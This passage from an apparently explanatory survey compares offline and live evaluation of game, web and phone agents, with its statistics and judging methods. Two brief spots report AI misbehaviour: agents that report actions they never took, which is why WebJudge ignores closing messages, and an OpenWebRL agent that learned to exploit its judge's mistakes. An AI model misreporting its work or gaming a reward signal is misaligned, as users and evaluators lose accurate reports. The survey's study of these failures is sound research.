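DeepMind's later work also found that predicting human actions was an unreliable measure of task success. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) introduced SIMA, an agent that follows instructions in commercial video games and in research environments including the Playhouse. The log probability it assigned to human actions had "at most a weak correlation" with its performance beyond the most basic skills. The team also showed the agent a still image with an instruction such as "jump" and checked which key it pressed. This gave a useful early signal but did not reliably predict success on longer tasks.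 *SIMA 2* (2025) reports the successor agent's success on tasks it carries out itself. Programs check the game state or on-screen text where possible, and otherwise five people rate each video.

### Problems with scripted tests and live users

Scripted tests let the agent act, so they avoid the problem of idle moments, but someone has to define success. In the 2021 tests, an agent that called an object "cyan" could fail because the scripted answer was "blue". A test of lifting has to specify how high the object must go, which may differ for a cup and a table. Correcting the rule for counting tasks changed an agent's score by up to 30%. Human players didn't get perfect scores either, partly because their idea of a finished task differed from the scripted definition.

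Scripted tests also cover few of the things people ask for. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), one agent trained on the rewards from six scripted tests did well on those tests, but people judged it poor at handling requests from real sessions.

Another agent learned from people's judgements instead. Raters watched recordings and marked moments when the solver made progress or went backwards, and a model trained on these marks supplied the reward. In live sessions this agent succeeded 89% of the time, which is 93% of the human rate, and clearly beat an agent trained only by imitation. It also did better on all six scripted tests, although it never received their rewards. Good scripted scores can therefore reflect general ability, but they are much weaker evidence of it when the agent was trained on those tests.

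Live evaluation can also mislead, because DeepMind found that people tended to give somewhat easier instructions to less competent agents. For example, a weak agent might succeed at 60% of easy requests and 20% of hard ones, and a strong agent at 90% and 60%. With equal numbers of easy and hard requests, they score 40% and 75%. If four out of five of the weak agent's requests are easy, its score rises to 52% and the gap shrinks from 35 points to 23. Between two agents of similar ability, the same habit could rank the weaker one higher. Running more episodes would not fix this, because the agents would still face different tasks.

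Different setters also ask for different things and judge success differently, and the same setter may vary from one session to the next. The correlations with live success therefore use an imperfect standard, and a measure could disagree with the live score because the live score is wrong. Live testing requires agents to respond in real time, and the largest MIA variant, with 165 million parameters, was too slow.

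### The Standardised Test Suite

DeepMind designed the Standardised Test Suite to give every agent the same requests while still letting it act. The test works as follows:

1. Researchers choose scenarios from recordings of two people playing together, which they have kept out of training.
2. The simulator recreates the house and replays the start of a session. The agent receives what the human solver saw, but its robot repeats the person's recorded actions.
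3. At a chosen moment, often just after the setter gives an instruction, the agent takes control.
4. The agent acts for a fixed time, and the system records the result.
5. People watch the recording and mark the first moment at which the agent succeeds or fails.
6. The agent's score is the share of these attempts that succeed.

The first version had 16 categories of ten scenarios each, covering skills such as lifting, arranging objects and answering questions. The researchers searched a month of recordings for scenarios that varied in difficulty. Each agent attempted every scenario ten times, giving 1,600 attempts per agent to mark.

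In one scenario, the setter asks the solver to use a pillow to touch the candle to the right of a yellow candle. One agent picked up the pillow and touched the correct candle. Another picked up the yellow candle and touched a cushion with it. The markers don't compare either attempt with the person's movements. An agent can therefore succeed by taking a different route to the pillow, while one that grabs the wrong object has to continue from there.

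The suite is a form of live evaluation that uses a recording to set up the starting situation. It removes two of the main faults of action matching, because it accepts valid alternatives and shows the consequences of the agent's own mistakes. These differences probably explain much of its higher correlation with live success. Another reason may be that its categories closely follow the prompts that setters receive in live evaluation, so the two tests contain similar tasks.

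An earlier version of the idea also worked well. The 2020 success rates came from videos of a test that replayed the human setter's actions throughout while the agent acted freely. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* reports that the best agent succeeded 57.0% of the time on that test and 59.0% with live setters. The live setters may have helped slightly by staying out of the agent's way.

Marking videos for the suite took less than a sixth of the human time needed to play with each agent, which would cut about 180 hours per agent to roughly 30. The team evaluated 5.5 times as many agents per month with 25% fewer people. It could also test agents that were too slow for live sessions, and repeat a scenario to see how consistently an agent succeeded. By the time of the 2022 paper, the team had evaluated more than 500 agents, and its best score on the suite had risen by 24%.

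People still have to judge the results, and they make mistakes. On reference recordings with known answers, their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on successes and on failures) was close to 90%. Human solvers averaged about 73% on the suite, while experts came close to 100%. The researchers reviewed 100 human attempts that markers had scored as failures. In 59 of them the player was at fault, and 25 of those players had made no attempt. The other 41 involved marking mistakes, overly strict marking or ambiguous answers. The human average that agents are compared with therefore includes people who didn't try.

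Automatic marking would save more time. In 2020 the team trained a model on human play to judge whether the solver had succeeded. Its balanced accuracy was 82% on human play and 62% on the best agent's play. Human raters reached about 90% across both. On average, the model's judgements still distinguished better agents from worse ones. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023) treated the same task as answering a question about a video, and showed that a large pretrained model could learn to do this for the playroom, real robots and videos of people.

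### The silent setter

The suite's most important limit is that the setter does nothing after the handover. The original person's later actions wouldn't fit what the agent does, so the researchers replaced them with "do nothing". If the agent asks which of two candles the setter means, it gets no answer. The agent also can't hand the setter an object in the normal way, because the setter won't reach for it.

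The suite therefore measures whether an agent can carry out a request from a realistic starting point, but captures little of whether it can work with someone. An agent that asks a sensible question and waits could score lower than one that guesses. The correlation of 0.81 suggests that this limitation mattered little for ranking the agents of 2022, whose tasks were mostly short requests. It could matter much more for agents that hold longer conversations.

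The researchers considered splitting a conversation into several scenarios, each testing one reply. But every scenario would begin with the person's earlier replies, so the agent would never have to deal with its own misunderstandings. They also proposed letting another trained agent play the setter. That would restore the conversation, but the score would depend on how closely that agent behaved like a person.

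The simulator must restore the house to the exact state it was in at the handover, which took considerable engineering and would probably be impossible in most physical settings. Scores can stall once an agent has mastered the easy scenarios and only much harder ones remain. The follow-up work on human feedback used a new set of 162 scenarios, drawn from sessions in which people had tried to give the agent requests that would be difficult for it.

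DeepMind notes that researchers can choose or remove scenarios to increase the correlation with live evaluation. This is a reasonable way to build a better test, but researchers should check the resulting correlation on agents they didn't use to select the scenarios. Otherwise, the selection may simply fit the quirks of the original agents.

### Building agents in a Minecraft-like world

In the IGLU (Interactive Grounded Language Understanding) competition, a person tells an agent what to build from coloured blocks in a Minecraft-like world. *IDAT* (Mohanty, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024) compared the offline scores of three agents from the 2022 competition with the preferences of people who played with them. The result seems at first to be more favourable to offline scores.

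"Offline" has a different meaning here from the one in a test of action matching. The agent received an instruction and moved and placed blocks by itself, with no user present. A program then compared the blocks it had changed with those it should have changed. The score, F1, combines precision (the share of the agent's changes that were correct) and recall (the share of required changes that it made):

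F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a task requires ten blocks and an agent places eight, five of them correctly, its precision is 0.625, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.56. The order of placement doesn't affect these scores. This is a live evaluation without a user, closer to DeepMind's scripted tests than to log probability.

For the human evaluation, each participant played the same building task with two of the agents, without knowing which was which, and chose the better one. There were 45 comparisons.

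| Agent | F1 without a user | Comparisons won with real users |
|---|---|---|
| Brain Agent | 0.254 | 17 of 30 |
| MHB-Pegasus | 0.178 | 13 of 32 |
| MHB (the organisers' baseline) | 0.150 | 15 of 28 |

Mohanty and colleagues see a correlation between F1 and human preference, but caution that it may not generalise. The two measures agree only that Brain Agent came first. The baseline had the lowest F1 but beat MHB-Pegasus by nine comparisons to six, so the measures rank one of the three pairs in opposite order. None of the margins is convincing. If people had chosen at random, 15 comparisons would produce a split at least as uneven as 9–6 about 60% of the time. Brain Agent's wins, by 10–7 and 7–6, are just as compatible with chance.

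Judges in the previous year's competition showed a clearer preference, though they compared only two agents. *Interactive Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment* (2022) reports that the leading agents had automatic scores of 0.365 and 0.34. Three judges watched pairs of videos in which the agents responded to the same instruction, and the higher-scoring agent received 88% of their votes on average. The judges didn't work with the agents, so this comparison doesn't cover conversation.

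In the 2022 competition, participants who did work with the agents complained that they responded poorly to commands, placed blocks imprecisely and didn't follow instructions. None of the three agents met their expectations or completed the tasks. Participants could not rate two agents as equally good or bad, so they could have clearly preferred one even when both had failed.

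## Web agents: from saved pages to live websites

DeepMind could return its virtual house to the exact moment before an agent took over, but researchers can't reset an airline's website that way. Working replicas of websites exist, but they are hard to build and so cover only a few sites. Researchers who want variety therefore test web agents on saved copies of real pages or on live sites. Several teams have run the same agents both ways, though none of these live tests involves a user.

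### Scoring on saved pages

The saved pages usually come from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of recorded tasks. Deng and colleagues picked sites popular in the United States and had workers invent and carry out the tasks. When the researchers cleaned up the recordings, they left out clicks that closed pop-up windows, but an agent on a live site has to deal with pop-ups.

Besides step accuracy and offline task success, they reported two scores for parts of a step:

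- Element accuracy is the share of steps at which the agent picks an acceptable element.
- Operation F1 compares the words of the agent's operation with those of the recorded one. If the person typed "Lisbon" and the agent types "Lisbon Portugal", two of the agent's three words (counting "type") are right and none is missing, so F1 is 0.8, although the step as a whole counts as a miss.

A page in the collection has more than 1,000 elements on average, too many for the language models of the time. The researchers' agent, MindAct, therefore uses a small model to pick the 50 most promising elements and a larger one to choose among them, five at a time. The right element was among the 50 only 85% to 89% of the time, so the agent had already failed more than a tenth of the steps before the larger model was used.

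MindAct achieved its best step accuracy, 52.0%, with FLAN-T5-XL, which the researchers fine-tuned on 1,009 recorded tasks. GPT-4, which got only three examples, reached 36.2%. GPT-3.5 reached 17.4%, partly because it often wrongly chose "none of these" on the grounds that the task couldn't be finished on the current page. That reason was usually true, since most tasks span several pages.

Deng and colleagues warned that their test would fail agents that took a valid route other than the recorded one. The test accepted equivalent elements on the same page but, unlike some current phone tests, did not list several accepted actions for a step. They also suggested live tests with human help as a next step.

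Researchers still use the recordings. *Why Generate a Click?* (2026) shows the agent part of the saved page, cropped so that the right element is visible, along with up to 64 candidates that include it. An agent on a live site may have to scroll to find the right button, and its list of candidates may not include that button.

### The same agents on saved pages and live sites

In *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024) ran four agents on 90 Mind2Web tasks, first on saved pages and then on the live sites. Two followed MindAct's text-only method, one with the fine-tuned FLAN-T5-XL and one with GPT-4. The other two were versions of the team's agent, SeeAct, in which GPT-4V looks at a screenshot and describes the next action in words. In one version, the model then picks the matching element from a list of text choices. In the other, a person does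 the matching, so it tests the quality of the model's plans but isn't an autonomous agent.

A person watched each live run, stopped any harmful action, such as placing an order, and decided whether the task had succeeded. The team updated dates in the instructions and replaced tasks that no longer worked. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Agent | Saved pages, every step matches | Saved pages, one mismatch allowed | Live site |
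|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XL | 4 (4.4%) | 22 (24.4%) | 8 (8.9%) |
| GPT-4 | 1 (1.1%) | 11 (12.2%) | 12 (13.3%) |
| SeeAct, text choices | 3 (3.3%) | 11 (12.2%) | 34 (37.8%) |
| SeeAct, person matches | 12 (13.3%) | 25 (27.8%) | 46 (51.1%) |

All four agents completed more tasks live than offline, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to tasks having several workable plans. The gains varied widely. FLAN-T5-XL doubled its score, while SeeAct with text choices completed eleven times as many tasks. A likely reason is that FLAN-T5-XL was trained on the Mind2Web workers' sessions and so tended to act as they did, whereas GPT-4V worked out its own plans. GPT-4V could also correct mistakes, and in one case it detected a wrongly formatted phone number and tried to fix it. Allowing one mismatch didn't improve the offline ranking, because FLAN-T5-XL scored twice as high as SeeAct offline but completed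 less than a quarter as many tasks live.

FLAN-T5-XL and GPT-4 also swap places, but the evidence for that swap is weak because GPT-4's live lead could easily be luck. FLAN-T5-XL leads by three tasks offline and trails by four live. The live evidence for GPT-4 would be strongest if it completed every task that FLAN-T5-XL did plus four more, but even then, two equally good agents would produce a split that lopsided one time in eight. FLAN-T5-XL's offline lead is better supported, because its step accuracy was 9 to 21 points higher, depending on the test set.

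The evidence that FLAN-T5-XL and SeeAct with text choices swap ranks is much stronger. FLAN-T5-XL had higher step accuracy on all three of Mind2Web's test sets, by 2 to 13 points, but SeeAct completed 34 tasks on live websites to FLAN-T5-XL's 8. Even if no task was completed by both agents, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

*WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) reports an independent comparison on 40 tasks. It measures both live task success and how many required milestones the agent reached, such as opening a certain page or applying a filter.

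| Agent | Step accuracy, saved pages | Offline task success | Milestones reached, live | Live task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindAct | 44.3% | 4 of 40 | 25.5% | 3 of 40 |
| GPT-4 | 28.4% | 2 of 40 | 41.1% | 4 of 40 |
| GPT-3.5 | 15.5% | 1 of 40 | 35.4% | 4 of 40 |

MindAct completed three of the 40 live tasks (7.5%) and GPT-4 completed four (10.0%), a difference too small to show which is better. The milestones are more informative because the 40 tasks contain about 180 of them, although milestones in the same task tend to be reached or missed together. If the share reached varies between tasks with a standard deviation of about 35 points, the standard error of GPT-4's 15.6-point lead is about 8 points. The lead is then about two standard errors, so it is probably real but not certain.

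This inversion may have other explanations. A fair comparison requires the same agent in both tests, and it is doubtful that this was the case. Mind2Web's recordings contain only clicking, typing and selecting, whereas the WebCanvas live framework also lets an agent search Google, open any address and go back. Pan and colleagues say they "attempted to reproduce" MindAct's original setting on live sites, so their version may have been weaker than the original.

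Websites had also changed. MindAct was trained on pages saved in 2023 and tested on live sites a year later, and Pan and colleagues partly blame its poor results on that gap. Scoring the agents on freshly saved pages as well would show how much of the drop came from newer pages and how much from having to act on live sites. The SeeAct comparison is less affected because it took place within about half a year of Mind2Web's release.

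The agent that did worse on live websites was also much the same in both studies. The MindAct agent in WebCanvas is a smaller version of the FLAN-T5-XL agent in the SeeAct comparison. Together, the studies are decent evidence that recorded tests overstated the ability of a model trained on the recordings, but weaker evidence about agents in general.

### Nine open models in 2026

*BrowserForge* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives both scores for a wider range of more recent models. The recorded test is a version of Mind2Web with screenshots. The live test, judged by a language model, is Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 websites introduced in *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025). Seven of the models below are general-purpose Qwen models. Tang and colleagues trained the two BrowserForge models from Qwen3.5 on 200,000 steps from automatically generated browsing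 sessions.

| Model | Step accuracy, saved pages (%) | Live task success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 23.4 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.5 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.2 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.0 | 29.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 41.9 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42.6 | 27.7 |
| BrowserForge-4B | 43.8 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 44.9 | 19.7 |
| BrowserForge-9B | 45.1 | 38.0 |

The Pearson correlation is 0.80, but much of it comes from the weakest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which is far behind on both measures. Without that model, the correlation falls to 0.46. DeepMind had the same problem in the Playhouse, where log probability mainly identified the poor agents.

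Eight of the 36 pairs are inversions, and six of those involve Qwen2.5-VL-32B. It scores 12 points higher than the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B on saved pages but completes fewer of the 300 live tasks, 59 compared with 66. That difference could be chance. Qwen3.5-9B completes 88 live tasks, 29 more than Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Chance is a less likely explanation for that gap, which is about 2.7 standard errors, although some large gaps are expected among so many pairs.

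But training on the generated sessions raised both scores for both sizes of Qwen3.5. Step accuracy may therefore be a fair way to tell whether a training recipe is improving a particular model, even where it is unreliable for comparing different kinds of models.

Tang and colleagues also looked at how the smaller BrowserForge model fails. In 71 of 100 sampled live runs, the agent got stuck repeating unproductive actions, a failure that a recorded test can't detect. In 29 of those runs, it clicked the same spot at least four times while nothing changed, and in others it kept going back or scrolling.

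### Deciding whether a live task succeeded

Pan and colleagues' milestones are one way to judge a task without access to the site's database. To find top-rated upcoming adventure films on Rotten Tomatoes, for example, the agent has to reach the page of upcoming films, filter by genre and sort by popularity. It can arrive through a search engine or the home page, and can filter and sort in either order. Where possible, the program checks the page's address rather than a particular button, because a button check breaks when the layout changes.

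The resulting collection, Mind2Web-Live, has 542 tasks and 2,439 milestones, and an agent succeeds at a task when it passes all of the task's milestones. Checking only the last milestone wouldn't be enough, because reaching it guaranteed that the task was complete in just 46 of the 104 test tasks. The method still depends on people foreseeing every valid route, so an agent that completes a task by a route they missed can be marked as failing.

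Human judges are more flexible but slow. Xue and colleagues ran six agents on all 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks and had at least two people label each of the 1,800 runs from its screenshots and actions, with a third settling disagreements. They then built an automatic judge, WebJudge, which works in three steps:

1. A language model lists the requirements in the task, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating.
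2. It scores every screenshot from 1 to 5 for relevance and keeps the relevant ones.
3. It decides whether the run succeeded, using the requirements, the chosen screenshots and the list of actions.

WebJudge ignores the agent's closing message, because agents sometimes report things they haven't done.

With OpenAI's o4-mini as the model, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of runs. Four of the six agents succeeded only about 30% of the time, so a judge that marked every run a failure would have agreed with people on about 70% of those agents' runs, which makes 85.7% less impressive than it sounds. Agreement was lowest for Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7, at 82.3%. People passed 56.3% of its runs and WebJudge passed 47.3%. Those figures imply that WebJudge failed about 40 of the 169 runs that people had passed, and passed about 13 that people had failed.

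An error rate like that is too small to obscure a 30-point gap between agents, and WebJudge's top two agents were the same as people's. Among the other four, which people scored within three points of each other, WebJudge ranked Agent-E second, while people ranked it last.

Newer judges appear to do better. *WebRetriever* (2026) describes NavEval, a judge that also reads the requests a page sends to its server, which show whether a filter was applied. On runs by three of the same agents, NavEval agreed with people 97.0% of the time, compared with about 85% to 87% for versions of WebJudge. NavEval ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model than WebJudge used, so the extra information may not explain the whole gain.

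A weak judge does more damage when an agent trains on its verdicts. In *OpenWebRL* (2026), Yang, Wu and colleagues trained an agent on live websites by rewarding runs that a judge passed. When they used a small general-purpose model as the judge, rewards rose but the agent did worse in the final test, because it had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

All these judges, human or automatic, assessed assigned tasks, and the people among them didn't need the results themselves. A real user might change the request halfway through or want the agent to ask before choosing, as Deng and colleagues pointed out in 2023. The tests also tend to leave out the steps a customer would care about most. Zheng and colleagues, like Pan and colleagues, excluded tasks that require a login and did not let agents place orders.

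### Expired tasks and other costs

Pan and colleagues sampled 780 Mind2Web tasks about a year after the collection appeared and found that 96 (12%) no longer worked on the live sites. They had already excluded tasks that mention particular dates or times, so the share in the whole collection was probably higher. They dropped another 142 because the task was ambiguous or its milestones were hard to define. Over the next three months, 7 of the remaining tasks expired and the recorded route changed for 11 more. Repairing a task took about half as much human work as annotating it.

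Xue and colleagues later checked 650 Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% were either invalid or had an outdated recorded route. That figure may include tasks that an agent could still complete by another route. The saved pages don't expire, but they show the websites as they were in 2023.

The computer's location can affect how many tasks an agent completes. In Pan and colleagues' live tests, GPT-3.5 completed 16.5% of tasks from a server in the United States and 8.7% from one in the United Kingdom. That 7.8-point difference is larger than GPT-4's 6.6-point lead over GPT-3.5 in the same study.

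Some sites block agents. Access walls stopped 9 of the 100 BrowserForge runs, and the judge counted those runs as failures. Yang and colleagues used a paid browser service that solves the puzzles sites use to keep out bots. They note that this makes their results harder for other academics to reproduce. They also report success rates that exclude blocked and disconnected runs.

The agent usually costs far more to run than the judge. In one of Yang and colleagues' training runs, 43,200 calls to GPT-4.1 as the judge cost about $545, or just over a cent each. On the *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard of HAL, an agent-testing project at Princeton, the listed cost of a single pass through the 300 tasks ranges from $5 to about $1,600. HAL warned in October 2026 that some of these costs are twice what they should be, but the range is very wide either way.

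### Live results in 2026

The scores from 2023 and 2024 are now out of date. In a 2025 human evaluation by Xue and colleagues, the best agent, OpenAI's Operator, completed 61.3% of Online-Mind2Web tasks. In March 2026, OpenAI reported 92.8% for its new model in *Introducing GPT-5.4*, using screenshots alone, and 70.9% for the agent mode of its Atlas browser. OpenAI released its next generation in September, and *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model finished Mind2Web tasks 1.9 times faster than its predecessor but gave no success rate for them.

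Small open models have improved as well. Yang and colleagues started with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that completed 32.0% of the tasks. Training it to imitate 412 successful runs by a larger model raised its success rate to 47.0%, and practice on live websites raised it to 67.0%. *RMSWeb* (2026) reports 66.4% and 68.1% for models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. The best BrowserForge model, which did not practice on live websites, reached 38.0%, just ahead of GUI-Libra's 36.7%.

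These scores can't be ranked together because they come from different judges. WebJudge rejected about 24% of the Claude Computer Use 3.7 runs that people had judged successful, and about 16% of such runs by Operator. At those rates, an agent that completed every task would score only 76% to 84%, so scores above 90% probably come from judges that reject fewer successful runs. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web*, a vendor's list of published scores last updated in April 2026, says that OpenAI used a different judge based on screenshots. The list's top score, 97.0%, belongs to an agent from the company Browser Use, which used its own judge.

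The choice of judge can also reverse a ranking. According to figures listed by Steel.dev, Claude 4.0 scored higher than Claude 4.5 when people judged (61.0% to 55.0%) but lower with WebJudge (47.7% to 59.3%). The figures come from Yutori, which makes a competing agent.

OSU NLP, the Ohio State University group that maintains Online-Mind2Web, keeps separate leaderboards for human and automatic judging. It has outsourced the human judging, and companies can now pay for a review. In the review described in Careerflow's *Submit Your Agent for Evaluation*, several trained reviewers judge every task.

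The group also requires agents to start from the named website, not from Google. Xue and colleagues had tested a simple agent that only ran a Google search and opened a result. It solved 51% of a sample from WebVoyager, an older live test on which companies had reported success rates near 90%, and 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web.

On the same tasks, changing the software around a model can affect its score as much as changing the model. On HAL's leaderboard, GPT-5 completes 42.3% of the tasks in the SeeAct framework and 32.0% in Browser-Use, while Claude Sonnet 4 completes 36.7% in SeeAct and 40.0% in Browser-Use. The models' ranking reverses between frameworks, but each result comes from one run of 300 tasks, so GPT-5's lead in SeeAct could be luck.

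## Phone agents: attempts to make recorded tests predict live success

Phone apps are at least as hard to test live as websites. Song, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *ColorBench* that most apps need a login, and that an agent using someone's account could make unintended payments, delete data or leak personal information. Much of the research on phone agents therefore uses recordings, and several teams have tried to change the scoring to better predict live success. Some accept more than one action at each step. Others fill the agent's history with its own outputs instead of the recorded person's actions, which the usual test uses.

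### The recordings and the live test

Android in the Wild, released in 2023, contains 715,142 recordings of people carrying out about 30,000 different instructions on Android phones. AndroidControl, released in 2024, is much smaller but covers more apps. It has 15,283 tasks in 833 apps, with an average of 5.5 steps per task.

Researchers score agents on AndroidControl in two ways. In the "low" setting, the agent receives a description of each step, such as "tap the search bar", so the test mainly shows whether it can find the right place on the screen. In the "high" setting, it receives only the overall goal and has to work out the steps itself. UI-TARS-7B matches 90.8% of steps in the low setting and 72.5% in the high one, according to *UItron*. An agent in real use gets only the goal, so the high setting is the fairer comparison with live success.

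The usual live test is AndroidWorld, which has 116 tasks in 20 apps on a virtual phone. No user takes part. After each attempt, a program checks the app's state to see whether the agent completed the task. Im, Jo and colleagues (2025), in *MobiBench*, counted 17,458 lines of checking code, or about 150 per task. They argue that the work of writing this code leads developers of live tests to favor simple, open-source apps, and found that AndroidWorld's screens have 23% fewer buttons and other elements than those in three other phone collections. A recorded test that predicts AndroidWorld scores well may therefore predict success less well in a crowded shopping app.

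### Demonstrations that failed

A test on recordings assumes that the recorded person did the task properly. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* for 120 randomly chosen test tasks from Android in the Wild. About 36% of the human demonstrations had failed (95% interval about 27% to 45%), commonly because the person stopped too early, did the wrong task or got a detail wrong.

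An agent that does every task correctly won't match the recordings of failed sessions, so its offline task success on this data would be at most about 64%. The effect on step accuracy is probably smaller. If a person does everything right but stops one step early, for example, only the last reference action is wrong.

Pan and colleagues also ran three agents on the 120 tasks, using a virtual phone they built, and had people judge the results. CogAgent succeeded most often, followed by the smaller of two versions of an agent called Auto-UI. The larger version almost never succeeded, although it had a higher action-matching score than the smaller one.

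The researchers compared the rankings using Kendall's correlation, which is the share of pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Action matching scored 0.67 against the human judges. The rankings covered four sets of attempts, one from each of the three agents and one of human demonstrations. These make six pairs, so a score of 0.67 means the two measures put one pair in opposite orders. But half of the pairs compare an agent with the human demonstrations, which came first on every measure. Among the three agents alone, one of the three pairs is in opposite orders, and the correlation falls to 0.33.

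This is only one inversion, and the matching and live scores didn't come from the same set of tasks. Pan and colleagues took the matching scores from earlier papers, which had averaged them over larger parts of the collection. But the larger Auto-UI did so poorly in the live test that the choice of tasks is unlikely to explain it.

### Accepting several actions at each step

Im and colleagues tried to avoid penalizing agents for valid actions that differ from the recorded ones. Recording every route through a task would be impractical because routes multiply at each step. For 105 tasks from AndroidWorld, they estimated that annotators would have to visit about 6,500 screens, compared with 991 for a single route per task. They therefore kept one recorded route per task and listed all the valid actions on each of its screens.

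MobiBench has 508 tasks in 66 apps, with an average of 2.95 valid actions per step. Two language models proposed actions that could advance the task, and 27 annotators removed the wrong ones and added any that were missing. Three annotators then checked each step and decided by majority vote.

The researchers ran one agent, M3A using GPT-4.1, on the 105 AndroidWorld tasks to see how much the extra actions matter. The figures below are averages over three runs.

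| How the agent was scored | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| Recorded test, one accepted action per step | 16.2 |
| Recorded test, all listed actions accepted | 34.0 |
| Live, judged by AndroidWorld's program | 30.6 |
| Live, judged by people | 32.3 |

Scoring against a single route understated the agent's live success by 16 percentage points, or half.

The figure of 2.95 may overstate how often valid choices differ from the recorded one. If agents chose among valid actions at random, a test that accepts only one action would reject about two in three valid choices, and agents would almost never match a whole session. But M3A's score fell by only about half. AndroidWorld tasks average 9.4 steps, so when every step must match, a fall of that size would result if about 92% of the agent's valid actions were the same as the recorded person's.

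Single-route scoring can also shrink the differences between agents. In their best configurations on all 508 tasks, GPT-4.1 completes 42.7% and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini 32.7% when the test accepts all listed actions. When it accepts only one action per step, they complete about 27% and 23%. GPT-4.1 still leads, but by about four points instead of ten, so researchers would need more tasks to detect the difference.

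### What the 94.72% agreement measures

Im and colleagues report that MobiBench has 94.72% agreement with human evaluators. This sounds as if the test and the human judges gave the same verdict on about 95 tasks in 100. The paper doesn't give a formula, but the figure matches a comparison of the two average success rates:

agreement = 1 − |offline success − live success| ÷ live success

The rates in the table give 1 − 1.7 ÷ 32.3, or about 94.7%. The same formula reproduces the published agreement figures for AndroidWorld's program (94.90%) and single-route scoring (50.15%).

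If the researchers calculated it that way, the figure doesn't show that an agent passes the same tasks on the recordings as it does live. An agent could pass 36 of the 105 tasks on the recordings and 34 entirely different ones live, and the agreement would still be about 94%.

The averages hide errors that partly cancel out. On the 16 tasks with the most crowded screens, MobiBench estimated the agent's success rate at 47.9%, but it was 17.4% when people judged its live attempts, a difference of about five tasks. On the simpler screens, MobiBench's estimates were slightly too low, by three to five points. Agreement could therefore have been much lower on a collection with more crowded screens. Such screens appear in 42% of all MobiBench tasks, but in only 15% of the tasks used in this comparison.

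The comparison also involves only one agent, so it can't show whether MobiBench ranks agents correctly. One result suggests it sometimes misranks them. GUI-Owl-7B completed none of MobiBench's tasks but 66.4% of AndroidWorld's live tasks, according to Qu and colleagues. Im and colleagues found that such small, specially trained models fail mostly at two actions, opening the app and declaring the task finished. Without those two steps, GUI-Owl-7B's MobiBench score rises to 36.2%.

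They suggest that the models saw too few examples of these actions in training, since each occurs only once per task. But a model that couldn't open apps or finish tasks would be unlikely to complete two thirds of a live test. It seems more likely that GUI-Owl-7B does these things in its own way, such as by tapping an app's icon on the home screen, which the recorded test marks as wrong.

### Returning the agent to the recorded route

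When an agent chooses a valid alternative, MobiBench marks the step correct and shows the next screen on the recorded route. It also writes the agent's history as if the agent had taken the recorded action. This keeps the history consistent with the new screen, but the agent never has to carry out the rest of its own plan.

Suppose the person in the recording taps a button marked "Under €120", while the agent opens a menu of all filters, where setting a price would take five more taps. Both actions are valid, and the test marks the agent's choice correct. It then shows the agent the filtered list of hotels, so the agent gets credit for navigating a menu it never saw. The agent's history also lists a tap on the "Under €120" button, which it didn't choose.

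MobiBench scores agents too high on crowded screens. Im and colleagues think this is because people who record a task tend to take the most direct route, and the test puts an agent that prefers a longer route back on the short one after every step. In live use, that agent would have more steps to complete and more chances to make a mistake.

However, the test is stricter than live use in one way, because a single invalid action fails the whole task, even if the agent would have noticed the mistake and gone back. The recordings also leave out crashes and unexpected pop-ups. The overall score depends on how much the extra help on long routes makes up for having no chance to correct mistakes, and this may differ between agents.

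### Graphs of recorded screens

ColorBench lets the agent follow its own route by joining many recordings into a graph. Each node is a screen, and each link is an action that leads from one screen to another. If the agent taps a button, the test shows the screen at the other end of that link. The agent can make a mistake, notice it and go back.

Song and colleagues built the graph by exploring apps systematically, merging screens that looked alike and checking the result by hand. The test has 175 tasks, 101 of which involve more than one app, and the shortest route averages just over 13 steps. Every task has at least two correct routes and several typical wrong ones. The test also records which parts of a task the agent completed, so a failure near the end of a long task still provides some information.

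Every screen in the graph is a recording, but the agent's actions determine which one it sees next, so this is a form of live evaluation without a user. It resembles DeepMind's Standardised Test Suite, except that the suite had a working simulator that could respond to anything the agent did. A graph covers only the actions that someone included, so if an agent finds a good route that the researchers missed, there is no screen to show it.

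Graphs are most useful for apps where a mistake would have serious consequences. *ElderBench* uses recorded task graphs for 119 tasks in five apps, including payment, ride-hailing and travel apps, and runs another 130 tasks live. Because the two sets contain different tasks, a difference between an agent's two scores could come from the tasks or the testing method.

### Keeping the agent's own history

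Lu and colleagues changed a different part of the recorded test, the history. Their semi-online evaluation replaces the person's history, which contains no reasoning, with the agent's own actions and reasoning. It works as follows:

1. Show the agent the goal and the first recorded screen.
2. Let it reason and choose an action, and compare the action with the reference action.
3. If they match, add the agent's own reasoning and action to its history, show the next recorded screen, and repeat from step 2.
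4. At the first mismatch, stop.

The test gives two results for each agent, calculated over all sessions:

progress = average of (steps matched before the first mismatch ÷ steps in the session)

semi-online task success = sessions matched to the end ÷ all sessions

The overall score is the average of the two. In the hotel example from the start, the agent missed only the fourth of six steps, where it sorted by price. Its step accuracy was 83%, but its progress was 50% because the test stopped at the fourth step. If it had missed the first step instead, its step accuracy would still be 83%, but its progress would be zero.

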